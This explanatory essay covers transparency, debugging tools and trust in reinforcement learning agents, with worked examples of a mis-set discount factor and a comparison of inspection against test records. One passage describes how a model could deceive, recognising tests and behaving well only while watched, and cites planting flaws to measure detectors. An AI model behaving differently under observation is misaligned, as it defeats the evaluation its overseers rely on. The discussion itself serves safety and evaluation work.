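# Transparency and Debuggability of Learned Agents as a Condition for Trusting Them in Deployment

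## Learned policies and the tools for looking at them

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training, whereas older control software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Learned agents are usually trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have applied the method to computer games, robots and recommendation systems. Most present-day agents store the rule in a neural network as a very large set of numerical weights, and reading the weights does not tell anyone what the agent will do or why.

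A developer can know how well an agent scored in testing without knowing what produced the score. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what drives an agent's actions, and debuggability is the degree to which they can trace a fault to its cause and repair it. Researchers disagree over whether an agent needs either property before people rely on it, or whether good test results are enough.

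### A treasure hunt on a small board

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice environment small enough to work through by hand. It is a six-by-six board with large treasures worth 10, small treasures worth 1 and pits worth −5. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the board holds one treasure of each size and a run ends when the agent reaches either.

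The state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here, it consists of the positions of the agent, the treasures and the pits. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, as OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* points out. An action is one step up, down, left or right. After each step, the environment returns a reward, which is zero on an empty square. A rollout is one recorded run from start to finish.

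Training aims at the return, the total reward of a run, usually with later rewards counted for less. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, use the standard definition:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onward, each R is the reward at a later step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is two moves from the small treasure and six moves from the large one. Going for the small treasure yields 0.99 × 1, or 0.99, while going for the large one yields 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 9.5, so the longer walk gives a much higher return.

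The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. It may specify one action for each state or a probability for each possible action. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. For example, if the policy takes the agent to the large treasure, the starting square has a value of about 9.5. A trained agent has only an estimate of this function, and the estimate can be wrong even where the policy does well.

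Many agents learn a policy and a value function together, an arrangement called actor-critic, and often a single network produces both as separate outputs. On the board, the actor outputs four probabilities, one for each direction, and the critic outputs the predicted return from the current square. Training makes a move more likely in a given state if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. Developers can also plot the difference between prediction and outcome at each step, called the temporal-difference error, to look for faults.

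Rachum and colleagues plan to plant faults in agents, including one they call mild myopia, in which somebody has mistakenly set γ to 0.3 instead of 0.99. The small treasure, two moves away, is then worth 0.3, and the large one, six moves away, is worth 0.3⁵ × 10, or about 0.02. At this setting, the large treasure is worth less than the small one whenever it is two or more steps farther away. At 0.99, it would have to be 230 steps farther away, and no direct route on such a board is nearly that long.

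The program with the mistake runs to the end without raising an error. Its agent avoids the pits and reaches a treasure every time, so a developer who did not know that 10 points were available might well consider the result a success.

### Why a fault is hard to find

An image classifier trains on a fixed collection of labelled pictures. If it mistakes wolves for dogs, a developer can inspect the pictures of wolves in that collection. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam et al., 2021), which classifies real faults, observes that training data in this sense does not apply to reinforcement learning programs, because the agent learns from information produced by its own interaction with the environment.

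A fault in the agent's behaviour therefore also skews the data it learns from. Once the short-sighted agent has settled on the small treasure, it seldom visits the far side of the board, so it gathers little experience there to correct its estimates. Bouchoucha and colleagues note a further consequence for the loss, the error measure that training reduces. In ordinary deep learning, the loss should generally fall as the model improves. In reinforcement learning, the data shift as the agent changes, so the loss may rise or fall without the agent getting worse or better.

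Delayed rewards make mistakes even harder to trace. A wrong first step on the board makes the agent miss a treasure it would have reached five moves later, and the reward does not show which step was wrong. The blog post *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021) describes a policy in a strategy game that controlled a unit that gathered resources and built more units. The policy worked very well until it began to build, after which its movement was random. A coding error was shuffling the units' position data at every time step. The error presumably did no visible harm earlier because, with only one unit on the map, there was nothing to shuffle.

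That bug at least left a clue. Another in the same post, a single input that the programmer had forgotten to rescale, lowered performance and took more than a month to find. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide for newcomers to the field, Achiam (2018) writes that broken reinforcement learning code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program appears to run normally but the agent never learns the task. The cause is usually a wrong equation or data sent to the wrong place. Achiam also warns that an agent may perform acceptably in one environment despite a serious bug, and that luck in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run, can make a method look better or worse than it is. He recommends using at least three seeds and preferably ten or more. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes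 how slow debugging can be. He would start a run to test a guess, find the next morning that the guess was wrong, and be no further on after a week. He became more productive when he ran fewer experiments and spent longer working out what he could learn from each.

Some debugging can be automated. RLExplorer, built by Bouchoucha and colleagues, monitors training and warns when a quantity departs from its normal course. For example, the randomness of the agent's choices should start high and decline gradually; a sudden drop can mean that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on a short-sighted policy. On 11 faulty programs from the question site Stack Overflow, RLExplorer diagnosed the fault in 83% of cases, and in a trial with 15 practitioners, using it uncovered 3.6 times as many faults as manual debugging. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and the Stack Overflow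 programs came from people who already suspected a problem. Developers might not suspect one in an agent like the short-sighted treasure hunter.

The same need has appeared with agents that call outside software tools. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that training runs for these agents are long and increasingly continuous. In January 2026, Hugging Face added a set of training diagnostics to TRL, its library for training language models.

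### Tools, by the question they answer

There are many tools for examining a trained agent, but no agreed way of sorting them. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and divides them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Milani and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explanations of which inputs mattered, how training shaped the agent, and how it behaves over the long run. Sorting the tools by the questions they can be used to answer is more practical for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent.

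Recorded rollouts show what the agent did. A summary method such as HIGHLIGHTS saves the viewer time by selecting short clips around the states where the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own estimates.

Attribution scores how much each input to the network contributed to a single action, for instance by calculating how the network's output changes when that input is absent. These scores form a saliency map when drawn over an image.

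Extraction methods approximate the policy as a whole by training a decision tree or a short program to imitate the network, so that a person can read rules such as "if the small treasure is nearer, go there". Because the tree or program is a substitute for the network, it explains the agent only to the extent that the two agree.

Feature analysis examines what the network computes on the way to an action. Researchers look for patterns in its internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as the distance to the large treasure, and may then alter a pattern to see whether behaviour changes.

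Formal verification proves that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Statistical model checking, a related technique, samples runs and gives a degree of confidence that the property holds. On the board, proving that the agent never steps into a pit only requires checking every square. The short-sighted agent would pass this check, because the property doesn't cover whether the agent finds treasure.

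Some of these tools are black-box methods, which use only the agent's inputs and outputs, as in a recording of a rollout. Others, such as feature analysis, are white-box methods, which need access to the network's internal computations. Outside examiners often lack that access, which limits them to black-box methods.

Researchers have studied these questions very unevenly. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, only 55 compare their method's explanations with those of another, so a developer usually can't learn from the literature which tool suits a given fault.

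### Understanding a fault, repairing it and trusting the agent

Transparency does not guarantee debuggability, because a developer can see what an agent does without knowing which fault causes it. Reward clipping, a common training technique, cuts all rewards to a narrow range, and on the treasure board it can turn both 10 and 1 into 1. An agent trained this way, with γ correctly at 0.99, walks to the nearest treasure just as the short-sighted agent does. From the starting square, their rollouts could match move for move, and an accurate decision tree extracted from either might well contain the same rule about the nearer treasure. A developer who read that rule and raised γ to 0.99 would fix only the short-sighted agent, since the other already has that value.

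Two checks would distinguish the faults. The developer can read the critic's prediction on a square right beside the large treasure, where a well-trained short-sighted agent predicts a return of 10 and the clipped agent predicts 1. Or, if the agents trained on varied boards, the developer can move the treasures so that the small one is one step away and the large one two. The short-sighted agent then values the small treasure at 1 and the large one at 3, so it takes the large one. The clipped agent values them at 1 and 0.99, so it takes the small one. Moving the treasures is an intervention test, in which the developer changes one thing and checks whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The developer can run this test without looking inside the network, but must already have both explanations in mind.

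Tools differ in how well they support this back-and-forth. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), Amitai, Amir and Avni tested how well people could identify an agent's faults using HIGHLIGHTS or ASQ-IT, a system that lets people query the agent's behaviour. According to Rachum and colleagues, people who watched the fixed HIGHLIGHTS summaries made more correct first guesses, and ASQ-IT had an advantage only once participants went back to check their guesses.

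Rachum and colleagues would make repair itself the measure of an explanation. In their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation tool, and tries to mend the agent. The score is

(performance after repair − broken performance) ÷ (fault-free performance − broken performance),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the broken agent averages 1 point, a fault-free one 9 and the repaired one 7, the score is 0.75. Subtracting what the same model achieves with no tool gives the tool's own contribution. The benchmark is still a design without results, but one of its hypotheses is worth keeping in mind: for at least one fault, some tool will leave the repairer worse off than no tool, by reporting a symptom that is real and is not the cause. Rachum and colleagues also concede that a tool might raise the repair score by short-circuiting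 understanding. A developer can sometimes retrain an agent until it works and never learn what was wrong.

A person's trust in an agent can also differ from the agent's trustworthiness, which is whether it is reliable enough for the job. Trust is calibrated when the person's confidence matches the agent's reliability. An explanation can change that confidence immediately, but the agent stays the same until somebody alters it. Rachum and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations manipulated users' trust, though the experiments used classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents. Satisfaction ratings, a common way to evaluate explanation tools, are therefore poor evidence about the agent itself. Two other common tests are whether a simplified model reproduces the agent's outputs and whether a person can predict them. Both at least involve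 the agent's behaviour, but someone could predict the short-sighted treasure hunter perfectly and still think it was working as intended.

People also want different things from an explanation. Rachum and colleagues distinguish developers, who want to know why an agent fails, from users, who want to know whether they can trust it, and regulators, who want accountability for systems that affect the public. In another of their planned faults, an agent that cools a data centre has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The developer needs to find the faulty sensor, the night-shift technician needs to know whether to leave the agent in charge until morning, and a regulator would want a record of who knew what. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) instead distinguishes the occasions on which explanations are used.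 Debugging covers checks before deployment and investigations after something has gone wrong, while teaming covers explanations used by people who work alongside the agent.

In practice, engineers benefit most from explanation tools. A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited by Rachum and colleagues, found that the main users of deployed explanation systems were machine-learning engineers debugging their own models. There is little evidence about other users, since only 55 of the 238 papers in Saulières's count included a user study of their method.

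## Whether trust needs inspection or only a test record

Someone who wants learned agents to be transparent may be making any of three claims. The most demanding is that inspection is necessary, so nobody should rely on an agent without it. Another is that inspection is sufficient, so an agent whose workings look sound needs no further check. The most modest is that inspection provides useful evidence, which people should weigh with test results and anything else that bears on the agent's reliability.

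The dispute is over whether inspecting an agent is necessary for trusting it or merely useful. Hardly anyone argues that inspection is enough, since a decision tree extracted from an agent can look sensible and still output different actions from the network's.

This dispute is harder to follow because "transparent" has more than one meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that it can refer to the training algorithm (whether it settles on a unique solution, for example) or to the model's parameters (whether people understand what each one represents). A developer may know a great deal about the algorithm without understanding any of the parameters. Here, inspection means any examination of how an agent arrives at its actions, while a test record consists only of the results of its runs.

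### Policies that tests cannot tell apart

Suppose a developer tests a treasure-hunting agent only on boards where the large treasure is nearer than the small one. A policy that heads for the most valuable treasure and a policy that heads for the nearest will make the same moves on all of these boards and get the same scores. On a board where the small treasure is nearer, the first policy collects 10 points and the second collects 1.

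The argument that inspection is necessary generalises from cases like this. If two policies choose the same action in every tested situation, any score calculated from those tests must be the same for both, whatever they do elsewhere. If 100 situations remain untested and each allows four moves, 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰, fit the same test record. Some of these policies fail by goal misgeneralization, which means they stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, as an agent did in the game CoinRun.

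The argument does not apply if the tests cover every case. With one agent, one treasure of each size and one pit, the six-by-six board has 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 possible arrangements, about 1.4 million, and a computer can check the agent's move in every one. A developer who has done that does not need to understand the network. With three large treasures, three small ones and three pits, there are more than 4 trillion arrangements, and most developers would test only a sample. For an agent that steers by camera images, testing every input is not feasible.

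Every inference from past cases to new ones can fail, not only those about learned agents. A bridge that has carried lorries for years might collapse under the next one. But engineers know which differences between lorries matter to a bridge, such as weight rather than colour. A developer who has only the treasure hunter's score does not know whether value or distance affects the agent's behaviour. Inspection is useful to the extent that it supplies that knowledge.

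Some inspection tools don't show what the agent will do outside the test boards. A decision tree trained to imitate the agent on those boards has no information about its behavior on others, so the two policies above could yield the same tree. The network's weights determine what the agent will do on every board, but people have to be able to work out that behavior from the weights.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to inspect the predictions of an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that send troops down two lanes to attack the opponent's bases. Before each purchase, the agent looks two steps ahead, using learned models to predict the next state of the game and its chance of winning. Users write rules that these predictions should never break. For example, a base cannot regain health, and swapping the top and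 bottom lanes should swap the predictions. A program then searches the agent's predictions for violations. In a study with AI researchers, participants found previously unknown flaws in the agent's reasoning.

Lam and colleagues argue that an average score can miss such errors, which may surface only as rare but serious failures after deployment. But a broken rule may not cause the agent to lose games. The method also works only if people can read the states the agent predicts. This rules out agents such as MuZero, which plans using internal representations that nobody can yet reliably translate.

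Amodei (2025), who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that large language models might learn to deceive people. Developers look for deceit by talking to the models, but he considers outward behaviour unreliable evidence of whether a model is deceptive, and compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. An agent that could recognise a test could behave like an honest agent throughout testing and differ from it only in use, so adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

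Amodei's remedy is a "brain scan", an examination of a model's internal activity that would be very likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie. Anthropic aimed for interpretability, the study of how these models work internally, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It had identified over 30 million recognisable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most.

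Amodei comes close to saying that inspection is necessary for the most powerful systems, since he finds it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. Yet he opposed legally requiring scans of their internals at the time, because it was unclear what a law should ask companies to do. His argument gives a good reason to distrust a clean behavioural record when a system could be deceptive, but it does not show that current inspection tools can supply the evidence the record lacks.

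### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can follow for high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, rather than rely on separate explanations of black boxes. Such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model. If 10% of explanations disagree with the model, a user who can't tell which ones are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

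Close agreement between two models' outputs doesn't show that they use the same information. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't.

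Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also prone to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed false assumptions and faults in the data.

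Rudin proposes a partial ban on black boxes, under which nobody should deploy one for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Most of Rudin's examples are predictions from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. A treasure hunter that receives the positions of everything on the board could probably use a short list of rules too. Agents that work from images don't start with such facts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The proposed rule leaves open what people should do with an agent when no readable model performs as well. Rudin's doubts about after-the-fact explanations apply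 fully to that agent, because its developers may have no other kind of explanation.

After-the-fact explanations can still be useful. Rudin describes a medical network that was picking up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not anything about the patient's anatomy. Rudin thinks even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. A trial at a hospital with different equipment might also have revealed it, but the developers would have had to think of that trial, and the explanation would have shown them what to vary.

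### The case for a good test record

The opposing view also draws its main examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without a settled account of its mechanism. They relied on evidence that patients improved. Plausible explanations have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Supporters of this view conclude that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where people understand causes poorly, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means some patients will get the wrong diagnosis.

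Both sides cite a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked asthmatic patients as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Advocates of transparency see a dangerous error that only a readable model would reveal. Defenders of testing answer that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care, which nobody had validated it for. That answer is reasonable for a system that only predicts. But an agent that chose treatments could remove the care that made its prediction true, so its developers would need evidence about what happens when it acts.

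People who hold this view want more than a high score in development. They want developers to test a medical system on data from varied settings, compare it with ordinary care in a prospective trial, restrict it to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and keep checking it after deployment. Few of the game-playing agents in the research literature have such a record.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object to the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable when the world changes. In their example, an algorithm correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may lead doctors to operate on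 people who would have been well without surgery. Véliz and colleagues add that only randomised trials would expose this overtreatment. The example is therefore a good argument for testing an algorithm again instead of relying on an old test record.

Véliz and colleagues were responding to Durán and Jongsma (2021), who defend test records on philosophical grounds in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Durán and Jongsma argue that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability doesn't require anyone to follow the computation. For a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, it would include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether results depend on quirks of the model, the successes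 and failures of earlier systems, and the judgement of experts.

They also argue that transparency leads to a regress. If a tool explains an algorithm with a heat map or a decision tree, the user has to trust the tool, which may itself be biased or leave out important variables. Using a second tool to explain the first raises the same problem.

The regress counts more against separate explanation tools than against the readable models Rudin recommends, which don't require trust in a second algorithm. But it doesn't make explanation tools useless. Durán and Jongsma are right that such a tool needs evidence in its favour, but that evidence could be a record of how often the tool is right, which is the kind of evidence they accept elsewhere.

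Durán and Jongsma's position on whether trust requires transparency is not entirely clear. In one passage they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which Véliz and colleagues found hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Durán and Jongsma's reply, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), presents reliabilism as an alternative to transparency that does not require inspecting the algorithm. Different indicators support different degrees of trust, and researchers may add new ones. The most consistent reading is that transparency can be one indicator among several.

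Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its output but doesn't settle how to act on it. If a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, doctors may be justified in believing it and still disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms. They want people to deliberate before acting. A learned agent often acts without that pause, so a mistaken output may become a mistaken action before anyone has looked at it. A test record that is good enough for a system that only gives advice may therefore not be enough for such an agent.

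### The comparison with people

Hospitals and courts rely on people whose brains nobody can inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that society holds automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because it overestimates how transparent human decision-makers can be. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar suggestion from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

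Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises: that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and that if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, hold that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some kinds of situations.

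The premise about what follows from equal transparency looks weaker. Confidence in a human driver rests on a great deal of knowledge about human perception as well as on a driving test. Examiners can therefore assume that a person who stops for pedestrians in the test will also stop for one in an unusual costume. They can't assume this of a neural network with the same test result. A company can also install one policy in thousands of cars, so a single flaw is present in all of them, whereas human drivers have different weaknesses. These differences justify asking for more evidence about the agent. Inspection could provide some of that evidence, but wider testing might too.

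Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, offers a way of deciding between inspection and a test record. He considers opacity in medical machine learning a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model works in new settings and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Inspection then has to be compared with other ways of achieving those aims. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, is more sceptical, suggesting that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because a model can be useful even when its explanation is wrong.

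This leaves the claim that inspection is useful, which is a matter of degree. Simple calculations give a rough estimate of how much a clean test record or inspection report is worth as evidence.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 of a set of independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 0.001, or 0.1%. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time or more would therefore produce this record at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.1% the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

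This bound is less reassuring the more decisions the agent makes. With a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes a million decisions a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 results are successive moves from only 30 rollouts, and a rollout tends to go well or badly as a whole, the developer has closer to 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 10%. And if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 3,000 tests, its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on another 3,000.

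Above all, the bound applies only to situations like those tested. If 2% of the situations an agent meets in use are of a kind that never appeared in testing, and it fails in all of them, its overall failure rate is at least 2%. That is twenty times the supposed maximum, even though the bound was calculated correctly. The problem is worse when someone searches for the agent's weak points, as opponents did with the Go program KataGo despite its superb record. A random sample of ordinary situations gives no bound on failures that an opponent can deliberately cause.

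### A clean report from an inspection tool

Now suppose that experience with similar agents suggests a 10% chance that this one has a hidden flaw. The developer examines it with a tool that wrongly flags 10% of sound agents, and the tool does not flag this one.

Of 1,000 such agents, 100 would have a flaw and 900 wouldn't. The tool gives a clean report to 810 of the sound ones. If it catches 60% of flaws, it also gives a clean report to 40 flawed agents. The chance that an agent with a clean report is flawed is then 40 ÷ 850, or about 4.7%, roughly half the original 10%. If the tool catches only 20% of flaws, 80 flawed agents get a clean report and the chance is 80 ÷ 890, or about 9.0%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a clean report.

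The same arithmetic, known as Bayes' rule, gives the results for other detection rates:

| Share of flaws the tool catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |

A tool that catches 10% of flaws is useless here, because it flags sound agents as often as flawed ones. With the 60% tool, an alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, which would justify a closer look. Even a fairly poor tool can be worth running for the problems it finds, since the developer can check an alarm by other means, such as an intervention test. A clean report gives the developer nothing further to check, so its value depends entirely on the tool's error rates.

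Using several tools can help. If two tools each catch 60% of flaws and their errors are independent, only 16 of the 100 flawed agents and 729 of the 900 sound ones pass both, so an agent that passes both has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed. But two tools that examine a network in similar ways may well miss the same flaws, and then the second clean report adds little to the first.

A developer needs to know how often an inspection tool detects a particular kind of flaw before taking much comfort when it finds none. A tool that reliably finds a mis-set discount factor might never find deceit. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting known flaws and counting how many the tool finds, as they have done with language models, but flaws that training produces by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

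## Debugging an agent in training with Vizarel

Most tools for monitoring neural network training were developed for models that learn from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such set. A curve of average reward does not show which situations the agent has encountered or where its predictions are still poor.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a visual debugger called Vizarel to fill this gap. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) reports that a developer could connect the first version to a training program by adding two lines of code. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) presents an extended version and walks through an example of its use.

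### Temporal-difference error

The walkthrough relies on one quantity, the temporal-difference error. Deshpande (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis on the same system, gives the standard definition:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) is the critic's prediction of the return from the current state. The first two terms make up a revised prediction, made after the agent has received one more reward and reached the next state. Suppose the critic predicts 8, the agent takes a step that receives no reward, and the critic then predicts 9. With γ at 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 8, or 0.91. The original prediction was lower than the revised one, so training raises it by a fraction of the error.

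Deshpande describes the error as a measure of how far the critic's estimate is from the true value. The measure is indirect because it compares two predictions by the same critic, and both may be wrong. If a critic overestimated every state by 50 points, each error would change by only 0.99 × 50 − 50, or −0.5. Even a perfect critic can produce large errors when outcomes depend on chance. If a move earns either 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct prediction is 5, and every outcome misses it by 5.

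### From a large error to a suspected cause

The agent in the walkthrough controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Deshpande and her co-authors trained it with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method for actions that vary continuously, such as the force at a joint. The critic scores actions, and training shifts the actor towards those with higher scores. DDPG also trains repeatedly on past steps, which it stores in a replay buffer. Each entry records the state, action, reward and next state.

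The developer first loads a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved partway through training, and runs it for enough rollouts to cover a wide range of states. Vizarel can only display situations that arose in those rollouts. In a trial that Deshpande reports, the HalfCheetah rollouts took two minutes and preparing the displays took another 45 seconds.

An entry in the buffer contains too many numbers to plot directly, so Vizarel projects the entries onto a plane with a technique such as t-SNE, which tends to place similar entries close together. Each entry becomes a point, drawn larger if its temporal-difference error is larger. When the developer hovers over a point, Vizarel shows a picture of the runner at that moment. Selecting the point opens the rollout it came from, with the error plotted at every step, so the developer can see what the runner was doing when the error rose.

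The developer can also draw a loop around a cluster to see how actions and rewards vary within it. If the agent acts very differently in similar states and the errors there stay high, Deshpande and colleagues suggest trying a training method that reduces this variation.

In the HalfCheetah example, the error varies widely. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic overestimates the value of some actions, and suggest switching to an algorithm designed to limit overestimation. DDPG is prone to overestimation because it trains the actor to choose actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are too high. The critic then uses the inflated estimates to calculate the value of earlier states.

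The diagnosis is plausible, but the plot doesn't establish it. Vizarel displays the absolute size of each error, so the developer can't see whether a prediction was too high or too low. The developer could check this directly by running the agent many times from the same state and comparing the discounted reward it collects with the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 500 and the runs average 300, the critic is overestimating. Deshpande and colleagues report no such comparison, and they do not retrain the agent to see whether the suggested change helps.

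The sizes of the points can mislead too. Vizarel scales them relative to the smallest and largest errors in the buffer, so a buffer whose largest error is 0.01 can look just like one whose largest error is 100. A developer has to look at the original numbers before deciding that a large point matters.

The paper also does not measure any benefit to users. Deshpande's thesis reports a preliminary survey that asked people who use reinforcement learning whether they thought Vizarel would help them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average answers were 7.5 for identifying bugs, 7.0 for identifying improvements and 8.0 for telling whether an algorithm was working as intended. The thesis does not give the number of respondents, who were rating the help they expected rather than bugs they had found. Deshpande left a comparison with existing tools on set debugging tasks to future work.

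### A fault that leaves no error to plot

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 three steps later, and taking either one ends the run. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.99³ × 10, or 9.70. If someone sets γ to 0.3 by mistake, the later reward is worth 0.3³ × 10, or 0.27, so the agent takes the immediate reward. Deshpande's rule of thumb is that an agent effectively looks 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and fewer than two at 0.3.

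Once training has settled, there may be no temporal-difference error to plot. The critic learned with the same mistaken factor, so it predicts a return of 1 from the starting state, and the agent collects 1. Even on the long route, which the agent tried early in training, the critic's predictions agree with one another:

| State on the long route | Critic's prediction | Error with γ = 0.3 | Error with γ = 0.99 |
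|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the last | 0.9 | 0 | 2.07 |
| One step before the last | 3 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Last, where the next move earns 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The final column shows the errors a developer would see after recalculating them with the correct discount factor. These errors are large and point to the long route. But a developer who already suspected the discount factor could simply read its value in the program.

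Vizarel's other displays might still help. The map of stored experience would show few recent visits to the long route, and a developer who knew about the reward of 10 might ask why. The developer would have to rely on their own knowledge of the task, because the temporal-difference error measures the critic only against the objective the agent was given.

### Faults in real programs

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* is the best-known attempt to classify such mistakes. Nikanjam and three co-authors examined 329 answered Stack Overflow questions and 432 closed GitHub issues. After setting aside general programming mistakes and unclear cases, they sorted the remaining 27 faults into 11 types, which cover how a program interacts with its environment, how the agent explores, how its networks update and what its output layer produces. The classification does not mention the discount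 factor by name.

One of the faulty programs was supposed to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its programmer had forgotten exploration, so the agent always took the action its network rated highest, and its reward plateaued at a low level. The program runs and the agent learns something, but not enough, much as it would with a wrong discount factor.

Nikanjam and colleagues checked the classification with 19 researchers and developers. Each type of fault was familiar to at least 37% of them. Missing exploration was familiar to 89%, and 63% called it both a major fault and a hard one to fix. Three respondents mentioned problems with defining the task, including its reward function, but Nikanjam's team did not count these as faults in the program, so the classification leaves out some of the mistakes that make an agent competently pursue the wrong goal.

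The same team built DRLinter, which looks for the listed faults by analysing a program's code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, 15 of them synthetic, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. It works only on programs that use deep Q-learning, a common algorithm. This kind of checker is well suited to finding a missing step, such as resetting the environment. A discount factor of 0.3 is harder to identify as a fault because it is a legitimate setting that would be sensible in some tasks.

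### Looking for weak points before deployment

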